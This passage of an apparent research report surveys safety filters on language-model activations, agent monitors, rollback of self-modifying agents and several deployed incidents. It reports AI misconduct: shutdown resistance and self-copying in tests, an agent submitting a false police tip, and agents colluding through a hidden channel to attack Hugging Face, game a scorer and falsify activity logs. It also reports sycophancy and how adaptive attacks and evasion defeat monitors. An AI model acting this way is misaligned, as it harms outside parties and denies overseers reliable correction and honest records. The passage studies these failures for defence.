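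Tran and colleagues prove that the rule keeps activations in the learned safe set, or moves them towards it from outside. The proof assumes that the activations go where the filter sends them, at least over one step. It also covers only the learned set, which may not match what people consider safe. When activations are outside the set, the proof guarantees that the violation shrinks by a factor of exp(−α) per step. At the main setting of α = 0.01, the violation shrinks by about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens.

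The results were much better than that guarantee suggests. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without the filter and then with it. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
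| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The near-zero figures come from tests that used new harmful requests but the same nine attack methods that had produced the training data. Training did not include the adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model. This attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma-2-9B, where results also varied widely between runs. The adaptive-attack column is more relevant to a system that may work against its own filter.

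Tran and colleagues report that ordinary performance was preserved. This is roughly true of three models, but Qwen2-1.5B lost almost half of its mathematics score. The score was just as low when they cut α to a tenth, and three other steering methods lowered it to about the same level. The cause may therefore be something BarrierSteer shares with those methods rather than the strength of its corrections.

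Strengthening the correction on Qwen2-1.5B by raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 56 to 38.

Separately trained barriers also worked when combined. Tran and colleagues trained a barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud or leaking private information. Without a filter, 22.8% of Qwen2-1.5B's responses to the test prompts were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. Operators could therefore add a new limit without retraining the old ones.

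### A proof that keeps its distance

BarrierSteer acts only after the activations have crossed the learned boundary, so a response can stay just inside it indefinitely. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter can maintain a positive distance from the boundary, but their proof applies only to an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

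In their model, time runs through the network's layers, not from token to token, and it runs continuously. The filter adjusts the first token's activations, while a smooth toxicity score depends on those of the last. Let h be the distance between that score and its limit, and let ε be the margin to maintain. The filter uses a barrier-Lyapunov function,

V = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without bound as h falls towards ε. The controller has to shrink V towards its value at a chosen comfortable distance whenever h is below that distance.

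The paper sets the margin at 0.1 and the comfortable distance at 0.3. When the distance h is 0.2, an ordinary barrier rule with α = 1 would let it shrink by up to 0.2 per time unit, while the new rule requires it to grow by at least 0.115 per time unit. If h starts above the margin and is already changing at a rate the rule permits, it never falls below the smaller of its starting value and 0.3.

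The proof assumes the filter can apply corrections of any size and update them at every instant. It also requires the first token to have enough influence over the last token's toxicity score, which must be checked for the deployed weights. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, the component that passes information between tokens.

Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier filter. Neither filter let the system cross the limit, but 1.3% of trials with the new filter broke the 0.1 margin, probably because the program updates its corrections at intervals. The new filter's average correction was also about 56 times as strong as the ordinary filter's.

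The system crossed the toxicity limit in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one when the adversarial disturbance was bounded by 0.1. Doubling the bound raised these rates to 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models. Their proof is stronger than Tran and colleagues' because it guarantees a margin, but there is far better evidence that BarrierSteer works on real models.

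### From text to agents

An agent can do harm without producing offensive text, such as by sending a patient's file with a polite covering note. Marín and Chaudhary monitor such actions with RiskGate, a program that implements their Agent Viability Framework.

RiskGate sets limits on three measured quantities: the change in the agent's behaviour, the difference in how it treats groups of people, and the instability of the program's own adaptive thresholds. For each quantity, d = (limit − current value)/limit, cut off at −1. The viability index is

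VI = 0.5 d₁ + 0.3 d₂ + 0.2 d₃.

The program fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the line slopes downwards, dividing the current index by the rate of decline gives the predicted time until the index reaches zero.

An average can hide a single failing limit. In one worked example, a lending agent gradually rejects more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, the index is 0.76 and falling by 0.000624 per application, which predicts an exit in about 1,219 more applications. But the agent would cross the limit on unequal treatment after about 181 more. By the 500th application, it would be outside that limit with an index of 0.63. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but it overestimates the time left, which is the dangerous direction for an error. In their example, a separate target for unequal treatment triggers the intervention, and they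 suggest forecasting each limit separately.

RiskGate tightens its limits if the index falls below 0.3, the predicted exit is too near or any limit has been crossed. It may never loosen them by itself, so an attacker cannot make it loosen them. If a limit is already as tight as the settings allow and the agent has reached the edge of the acceptable set, the last resort is to shut the agent down.

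Tightening a limit can also lead to further tightening. Suppose the measured change in behaviour is 0.04 and its limit is 0.085, so d₁ is 0.53. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduces d₁ to 0.2 and lowers the index by about 0.16, although the agent has done nothing new. The lower index may then trigger more tightening. This could shut down an agent that has legitimately learned new work. Even an agent that has recovered from an excursion stays restricted until a person relaxes the limits.

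Marín and Chaudhary report no quantitative tests of RiskGate, so there are no measured detection rates, false-alarm rates or delays, and no comparison with other systems. Their lending example is calculated from assumed numbers. They also compare RiskGate's design with eleven documented failures of AI agents and rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one.

### Filtering text is not correcting goals

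BRT-Align and BarrierSteer could block some of the effects of a goal excursion. In the earlier formula for the chance of an irreversible act, P = 1 − exp(−rT), a filter lowers r. If it stopped 70% of irreversible acts, r would fall from 0.01 to 0.003 an hour, and P over ten hours would fall from 9.5% to 3%. But the wrong goal would remain, and T would not change unless the filter's alarms led someone to look for the cause.

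The 70% is an assumption, because nobody can infer it from tests on offensive language. Karnik and Bansal's method works with any classifier, so operators could define failure as text that leads to a deleted record or a leaked file. They would need many labelled examples of these failures, including the harmless-looking steps that led up to them.

The forecast would also have to reach much further ahead. BRT-Align forecasts to the end of one response, whereas the clinic's assistant acted on a bad note for ten hours. The activations for one token contain nothing about a note that the assistant has saved but not yet read. A filter could therefore raise the alarm only once the note had entered the model's context, which might be moments before the harmful action.

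### How learning can invalidate a filter

In the text experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed after the researchers built the filter. An update to the weights can change the activations a given text produces, so that the filter misclassifies the state. It can also cause activations that used to lead to harmless text to lead to harmful text.

The one-variable example shows the second problem. Suppose the filter assumes a growth rate of 0.5, but learning raises the real rate to 0.6. The viability kernel then ends at 0.5 instead of 0.6. At x = 0.5, the old filter with α = 1 requires a correction of only 0.15, while misalignment grows at 0.3. The system leaves the new kernel even though the filter worked as designed.

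Lutkus and colleagues prove how much error of this kind a barrier can absorb. Let γ be the largest mismatch between the real dynamics and the simplified model behind the barrier function h, and let L be the most that h can change per unit of state. The barrier then keeps the system within

h ≥ −Lγ/α,

provided that this whole region is safe. Suppose that L = 1, α = 0.5 and failure begins just below h = −0.2. A mismatch of 0.05 allows h to fall to −0.1, which is safe. If an update raises the mismatch to 0.15, h could fall to −0.3 and the guarantee no longer holds. They did not test language models, so applying the result to one that learns is an inference. But ordinary training does nothing to keep γ small.

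The best evidence that this happens in language models comes from a monitor rather than a filter. Nghiem and colleagues built an activation monitor that missed many more dangerous checkpoints when training changed all of a model's weights. A filter with the same fault would fail to act on the checkpoints it missed.

A learning system might also adapt to its filter. If training rewards whatever responses get through, it also rewards harmful responses that the filter mistakes for safe ones. Similarly, when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned reward hacking less often but did not hack less.

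Changes to memory or prompts are less of a problem for these filters because they don't alter the weights, so the relation between activations and later text stays the same. The changes may still lead the model into states that the filter's training data did not cover. RiskGate doesn't depend on activations, but its baseline for normal behaviour can go out of date as the agent learns.

### Re-certifying the filter after each update

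An experiment could measure how quickly filters lose validity as a model changes. Researchers would build a filter for one model and then continue training the model, with ordinary data in some runs and data known to cause emergent misalignment in others. At every checkpoint, they would test the original filter on new responses and compare it with a filter rebuilt for that checkpoint. Further runs would reward the model for getting past the filter. A classifier not used to build the filters should judge the results.

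The experiment would show how many updates a filter remains effective for, whether its misses increase before anyone notices, and whether rebuilding it restores the original protection. If rebuilt filters also failed on misaligned checkpoints, more frequent re-certification would not be enough.

Operators could apply the same test to each update before release and keep the previous version running until the new one passes. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful responses, they need to test it on about 300 harmful responses without a miss. BRT-Align would probably fail this test on Llama2-7b, where it missed 1.5%. If 4% of responses are harmful, operators need to generate about 7,400 responses to collect 300 harmful ones. Generating them one after another takes just under two hours at the 0.9 seconds per response that Karnik and Bansal measured for Llama2-7b.

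That would fit into the five-hour training cycle of Cursor's coding agent. It would not suit a system that changes its weights after every conversation, unless the system released its changes in batches. A pass would also apply only to the kinds of harmful response tested, so a new goal that led to a different kind of harm could still get through.

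## Experiments: undoing self-modifications

If a bad update passes every test, operators have to undo it. That is simple for a model with frozen weights, because they can reload the previous file. An agent that keeps changing its own memory, tools and settings is harder to restore. Researchers tested several ways to restore such agents in 2026, but they used ordinary software changes, and none of the experiments began with an agent whose goals had gone wrong.

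### Why an old copy is not enough

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvoUndo* why recovery has to begin before a change. In their example, an agent raises a timeout, the number of seconds it waits for a reply, from 30 to 60. Afterwards the setting contains only the number 60, so the 30 is lost unless something recorded it beforehand. The record also has to show whether the setting existed at all, because if it didn't, the right way to undo the change is to delete the setting.

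A complete copy of the old system would contain this information, but if the agent has since reorganised its memory, the restored version may be unable to read the new entries. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends a recovery package that also records which memory formats and tool versions the old system needs and how to convert the data back.

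Later updates may also depend on the one that operators want to remove. The clinic's assistant might have summarised its note about open tickets and then written a reusable skill based on the summary. Deleting the note would not remove the summary or the skill. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, found that agents without a way to repair such chains remained exposed to invalidated memories at rates of 69.8% to 94.3%. Their method withdraws everything derived from the bad entry, rebuilds what it can from valid sources and releases only what passes a check. This reduced exposure to zero, but only with a complete record of which memories had influenced which.

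Even deleting a memory directly can fail. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems in which none enforced revocation in every case. Two could return a revoked record together with its replacement, and ranked the revoked one first. If the agent has already acted on a bad memory, operators also have to work out which of its later steps to repeat. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) does this by tracing which claims, plans and tool results still have independent support.

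Effects outside the system are the hardest to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which operators can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which they can restore only in part. If an agent using the memory software in *MemTX* (2026) wrongly believes a customer is owed a refund, the software revokes the belief and quarantines any summary that drew on it. If the agent has already paid the refund, the software lists the payment as a leaked, irreversible effect. Each tool has a fixed label as reversible or irreversible, so the software cannot represent a payment that someone could cancel today but not tomorrow.

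### Useful changes with no way back

Sah and colleagues built a system, also called EvoUndo, to check whether operators could reverse an agent's changes to its harness, the software around a language model that includes its prompts, tools and settings. Let s be the harness before a change m. EvoUndo first records w(s), the information that recovery will need. It then makes the change, keeps a receipt r for anything the change created, such as a network connection, and runs a recovery program u. The result is

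ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r),

and recovery succeeds if ŝ matches s. In the timeout example, m(s) contains 60 and w(s) contains 30. A program that always wrote 30 would work here but would fail on a system that started at 45, so EvoUndo tries every recovery program on many starting states. The program has to succeed in all ten states used during development and in at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden groups, one of which contains unfamiliar structures.

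The researchers had a language model write changes for 600 tasks, together with the means of undoing them. Of the 478 useful changes it produced, 197 failed the recovery check. Changes to simple settings such as the timeout never failed this check. The worst results came from middleware, the chain of steps that each request passes through. In 75 of 100 middleware tasks, the model made a useful change that the recovery program could not reverse. Undoing an insertion there means restoring the other steps in their exact order.

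Next, gpt-oss-120b got up to four attempts to repair each failed recovery program. It repaired none of the 197 programs with any of four kinds of feedback, which ranged from a bare report of failure to explicit hints. It repaired six when asked for a fresh answer each time, without feedback. The same four kinds of feedback had each led to the repair of between 101 and 117 of 120 programs that the researchers had damaged on purpose, so success on artificial faults was a poor guide to success on faults the model had made itself.

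One obstacle was the language in which the model had to write its recovery programs. The basic version had no operations for restoring ordered lists, files or network connections. A mechanical procedure with privileged information could solve only 48 of the 197 cases in that version, but 191 in a richer one. The other obstacle was coarse feedback, which named the affected part of the harness, whereas detailed feedback listed each remaining difference from the original state. The table gives the number of cases the model repaired with each combination of language and feedback.

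| Feedback | Recovery language | All 197 failures | 48 solvable in the basic language | 143 solvable only in the richer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Basic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | Basic | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Coarse | Richer | 180 | 38 | 142 |
| Detailed | Richer | 167 | 34 | 133 |

The best result, 180 of 197, may not carry over to other models. On a sample of 48 cases that needed the richer language, gpt-oss-120b repaired 47 with coarse feedback, but Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 18. Adding detailed feedback to the richer language made gpt-oss-120b worse, but not Qwen3.8-27B.

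A much simpler method did better than EvoUndo in a further test. On 300 new tasks, the researchers made one change, followed it with a legitimate second change, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full copy of the old harness always failed, because it erased the second change too. Saving and restoring only the values that the first change touched worked in all 300 cases, while EvoUndo worked in 243. When both changes affected the same part of the harness, the simpler method worked in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the simpler method failed. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where direct copying is impossible, but they have not shown that it does better there.

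EvoUndo also compares only the final state of the parts of the system that its model of the harness includes. A recovery program could pass even if it switched off an approval step, did something that needed approval and switched the step back on, as long as it left no trace in those parts. The model doesn't include services run by other companies.

### Restoring the wrong version

Restoring a saved state exactly can still bring back a bad state. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved document, A, and then a newer draft, B, that fails a required check. If a later step crashes, a system that restores the latest save will resume from B. The paper defines recoverability as the ability to choose a starting point and a next action that current evidence supports, or to refuse to continue automatically.

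The researchers tested this with four scripted cases and 20 pairs of documents written by a language model. A rule that restored the latest save chose the disallowed version in all 24 runs. Each time, it restored that version exactly, and the agent then finished the task with a document that passed the final check. Checking only the accuracy of the restoration and the finished work would therefore have revealed no fault. A second rule, which restored the latest approved version, chose correctly every time, but the researchers had designed the cases so that the two rules would choose differently. The result is a counterexample to a common way of judging recovery, but it does not estimate how often real systems choose badly.

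In the clinic example, a backup made at three in the morning would contain the note about open tickets. If the assistant crashed at four, restoring that backup exactly would continue the excursion, and the assistant might still answer most enquiries well. The clinic would need to know when the excursion began so that it could choose a backup from before the note. An alarm usually comes after the excursion has begun, so the clinic can't assume that every backup made before the alarm is clean.

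### Deciding which updates to keep

Operators have less to undo if they adopt fewer bad updates. A common rule is to keep any change that raises the agent's score on a small set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models that repeatedly revised their own prompts. Between 30% and 42% of the adopted changes brought no real improvement. The rule reuses the same problems many times, so some useless changes score well by luck.

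PACE runs the old and new versions on identical problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and halves it whenever only the old one is. It adopts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. In the same experiment, PACE adopted the one real improvement in each run and nothing else. When the available improvement was smaller, it gained 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the looser rule. *SAGE* (2026) tests a similar gate on four larger models and reports fewer regressions than under the usual rule in 19 of 20 settings and no difference in the other.

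An update can also fix the problem that prompted it but break something else. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let agents write new rules for themselves while a separate program accepted or rejected them. To test a rule, the program replayed up to three sessions that had gone wrong and two that had gone well. Of the 383 rules it rejected after a replay, 211 had improved on the failure they were meant to fix but worsened a previously good result. On tasks where replay was impossible, the program used a weaker test and rejected nothing.

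Rules approved one at a time still did harm together. In one set of runs, an agent's advantage over an unmodified copy (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the gate. A periodic check of the whole set missed the decline because it was too small and too widely spread.

Lonkar's proposal, Evidence-Governed Evolution, deals with an evaluator that overrates the agent's updates. The agent proposes an update and operators freeze it. They test it on new data and require a worthwhile gain on at least one main objective. It must also perform nearly as well as a fixed reference version on every ability they want to protect, and satisfy hard rules such as limits on permissions. To correct for bias, operators score a separate sample twice, with the everyday evaluator and with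 a more trusted procedure, such as careful human marking. The estimated gain is

L = d − h₁ − (b + h₂),

where d is the average gain according to the everyday evaluator, b is the average amount by which it overstates gains, and h₁ and h₂ are allowances for sampling error. An update passes only if L reaches the required gain.

Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates under each of nine conditions. Useful updates raised the true score by 0.25, harmful ones lowered it by 0.10, and the rule required a gain of 0.05 to adopt an update. When the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25, a harmful update appeared to gain 0.15, and the uncorrected rule adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. It adopted none when the overstatement was 0.10 or less, because harmful updates then appeared to gain nothing. With the correction, the rule adopted no harmful updates under any condition.

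The corrected rule also rejected good updates. With 5,000 samples for each of the two measurements, it accepted only 52.6% to 76.2% of useful updates, depending on the evaluator's bias. The correction is meant to cancel that bias, so these shares should have been nearly equal, and the exact figures deserve some caution. With 20,000 samples, the rule accepted every useful update, but the simulated gains were large. To be confident of accepting an update that beats its threshold by 0.10, operators would need about 85,000 samples per measurement for the first update and 232,000 for the hundredth. The requirement grows because the rule spreads a fixed allowance for error over an unlimited series of updates.

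The correction fails if the calibration sample is unrepresentative. In one simulation, the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25 in the real test but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. Harmful updates still appeared to gain 0.10 after the correction, and the rule adopted at least one harmful update in each of the 3,000 series. A system that could tell the two samples apart might create such a gap deliberately. Lonkar has not tested the rule on a real agent, and notes that a rare catastrophe may barely change an average score. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds that adopting an update changes the conditions under which the update is judged. It proposes a correction but does not prove the combined procedure safe.

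### Practical limits on new updates

These experiments suggest several precautions, each of which slows learning to a different degree.

Operators can adopt an update in stages. Lonkar proposes that an update which passes its tests should first handle a small share of the work, with fewer tools and a cap on the number of actions. The agent could not change itself during this trial, since operators would otherwise be monitoring a different system from the one they had tested. If a system with a five-hour training cycle, such as Cursor's, had to complete a ten-hour trial before starting the next cycle, it would release fewer than two updates a day instead of nearly five. Lonkar's trial stage is untested, but Tayebati and colleagues tested an earlier stage, in which a new rule stays provisional until the evidence supports it. Their system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agent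 and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

During the trial, while the update is least familiar, operators can also block irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending files to outsiders, or require a person to approve them. The restriction should last much longer than the monitor usually takes to detect a problem. Zhang and Liu's system correctly refused permission in all 24 test runs where evidence had expired or an outside action was unresolved. None of these studies tested a trial period with such limits, so its benefit is an inference. The agent can keep learning from other work but gains little experience of the restricted actions. A system with wrong goals could also behave well until the trial ended.

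Backups slow learning less than the other safeguards do. In the test by Sah and colleagues, saving only the affected values took an average of 178 bytes per change, compared with 1,165 for the whole harness. The main loss comes from restoring a backup, which may discard useful learning along with the fault. In the longest tasks that Zhang and Liu tested, an agent that restarted from the beginning needed 16 attempted actions, while one that resumed from the last approved state needed nine. Neither study tested backups against an agent trying to damage them. The obvious precaution is to keep the copies where the agent cannot write to them.

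Finally, operators can rehearse a rollback before they need it. Lonkar recommends this without testing it, and EvoUndo is in effect an automated rehearsal in simulated states. Refusing every change that failed the first recovery check would have discarded 197 of 478 useful changes, or 41%. Letting the model repair its recovery programs, with coarse feedback and the richer language, reduced the loss to 17, or about 4%. On 300 new tasks, 30 recovery programs passed a rehearsal with two practice states but failed the hidden test. Raising the number of practice states to 20 reduced such failures to zero, but the stricter rehearsal also rejected 47 programs that would have passed the hidden test.

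### A system that resists restoration

All these precautions are much weaker if the system works against them. The earlier work on self-modifying agents suggests that a system in an excursion may protect its wrong goals. It might, for example, label a corrupted backup as approved. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible agent tolerates correction, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. An excursion could remove any of these dispositions just when operators need them.

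Direct evidence comes mostly from tests of shutdown and replacement. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's older model o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests in which it had a strong goal and found messages about being replaced. Thorstad doubts that such experiments reveal much about catastrophic cases. In the most comprehensive study he discusses, three of 13 models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, but they had been told to finish a task and had no instruction to allow the shutdown. Clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, and all of it in a follow-up by Google DeepMind.

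*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting requests to stop into recorded tasks. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. In sessions based on real developers' work, 61% of the refusals and delays came after the model had confirmed the signature. Models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished.

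These rates are weak evidence about excursions, because the researchers did not give the models wrong goals, and they asked the models only to stop. A model that resists stopping in order to finish a task may be easier to overrule than one that resists in order to keep its goals. The study also found the opposite failure, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed a false stop request hidden in a file 26 of 32 times after the researchers removed the signature check. If an agent takes part in its own restoration, an attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending a false order to restore an old, vulnerable version.

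### Recovery authority outside the system

Operators need not rely on the agent's cooperation if a separate program can stop the agent and load an earlier version. In the earlier one-variable example, this corresponds to correction that the system cannot block, so operators may count it when they work out which states are safe. Tayebati and colleagues set up their experiment this way. The agent could propose rules but could not edit the tests, the replayed sessions or the record of approvals.

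Zhang and Liu attacked such an arrangement. An isolated process owned the data, and the agent's side had to get a single-use permit from it before each change. The process blocked all 84 attempts to get around it. In another attack, altered software on the agent's side started the process with broader permissions than the operator had set, and the process made a change it should have refused. When the checker took its copy of the rules from the altered software, it found no mismatch and the run passed. When it used a copy the operator had saved separately before the attack, it detected the mismatch. This exposed the violation but did not prevent or reverse the change.

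The arrangement also depends on parts that Zhang and Liu assumed were secure, including the program that starts the isolated process, and a capable agent might attack them. In the sandbox tests described earlier, a recent model sometimes escaped undetected, although the researchers had told it to try. Tayebati and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent does not try to get around the gate or preserve its behaviour through another channel. Copies of the agent on other computers would be such a channel, and restoring the original would not affect them.

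An outside authority also needs to know when to act and which version to restore. If it relies on the agent's own reports to detect a problem, the agent can delay the restoration without touching the backup. That delay may give the system time to leave the capture basin, the set of states from which it can still return. The people who control the authority may hesitate to use it, particularly if the changed system is doing profitable work or argues well for its new goals.

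EvoUndo has a less obvious weakness of this kind, because the model that makes a change also writes the program for undoing it. Sah and colleagues check that program independently, but they check only its final effects. During an excursion, the model could write a program that restores every setting but does something harmful along the way. Operators could reduce this risk by having a fixed program write the recovery steps. Where they can copy the affected values directly, they don't need the agent to write a recovery program.

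## Deployed systems: short episodes and what they left behind

In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each released a change that made a widely used chatbot behave badly, and withdrew it within days. Both cases show how quickly a developer can reverse a bad change to a deployed system and what effects remain afterward, although neither was self-modification, because the companies made the changes themselves.

### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

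On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

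The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings even when its advice is bad.

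OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem and about two to fix it. The reversal was easier because OpenAI still had the old model and the new one had no control over the restoration.

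The reversal came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. OpenAI reported in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If we assume that one in a million of them took an irreversible step, that would be 500 people. Restoring the old weights also would not by itself delete anything ChatGPT had saved to its memory of each user during those days. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally.

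OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

### Grok's sixteen hours

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to users of the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the surrounding code brought back old instructions that xAI had retired, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that Grok drew on posts with extremist views and amplified them. It praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes.

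The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's public replies, though users could still talk to Grok privately. The company then removed the retired code, restructured the system and published a new system prompt.

An outside account suggests that the retired code was not the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. If so, 16 hours is only how long one of several causes was active, and removing the retired code would not have removed the others.

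xAI could delete Grok's posts, but people had already read them and could have copied them. Redwood Research's earlier warning about text on the internet applies here, because other AI systems may also read what Grok wrote.

### Claude on real websites

In the main cases from 2026, agents went beyond their instructions while working on a task. Most of these cases happened during tests, but they affected real websites and organisations.

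Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models: running commands on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms, obtaining restricted data and getting around the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

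In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The tip claimed the sender had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

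Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police about nine days after that. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when officers looked for the tip, they found it marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

The earlier formula for irreversible harm assumes that a faster alarm shortens an excursion, but here the act was over long before anyone could have responded. A faster alarm would still have helped, because the police could have deleted the tip the next day. If the website had forwarded the tip, investigators might have spent weeks on a false lead.

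Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of safety filter on actions is better suited to single harmful acts than a review months later. Anthropic says its new tools blocked all the cases from the October report in testing. That is weak evidence about new kinds of behaviour, just as BarrierSteer's near-perfect results on known attacks did not predict its results on an adaptive one.

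### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest episode involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises, intending each to work in isolation. Some of the exercises were impossible because of unintended faults. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found a channel for leaving one another messages. The first message on their main board appeared on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually sent over 70,000 messages and files. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 were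 taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked.

The agents attacked partly because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers that the exercises required, and as the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The mistake does not fully explain the attack, because agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

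The message board worked as a shared memory, so an agent that started with no plan to attack anyone could pick one up by reading it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. For estimating how often such attacks begin, the 700 attackers are therefore closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.

Agents also studied how to falsify records of their own activity. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. An operator who relies on such records to find when an excursion began may therefore restore the wrong version.

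The attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators don't know why so many ended then, so this isn't evidence that anyone could have stopped the attack on demand. Agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, but that incident was outside the scope of the investigation.

### The episodes compared

| Episode | Cause | Duration | How it came to light | How it ended | What remained |
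|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes combined | About five days | User feedback and internal signals | New system prompt, then the previous model | Effects of advice already given |
| Grok, July 2025 | Retired instructions, by xAI's account | 16 hours | Offensive public replies | xAI paused replies and removed code | Posts that people had read or copied |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Task on live web pages without a ban on forms | One submission | Anthropic's review, after 72 days | The act was already complete | A false tip in police records |
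| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Impossible exercises and an unintended channel | Several days | OpenAI's disclosure | Many agents' runs ended | An intrusion into an outside company |

How quickly people noticed the behaviour seems to have depended on who could see it. Many people talked to the two chatbots and could complain about them, but the false tip was in a transcript that nobody had examined.

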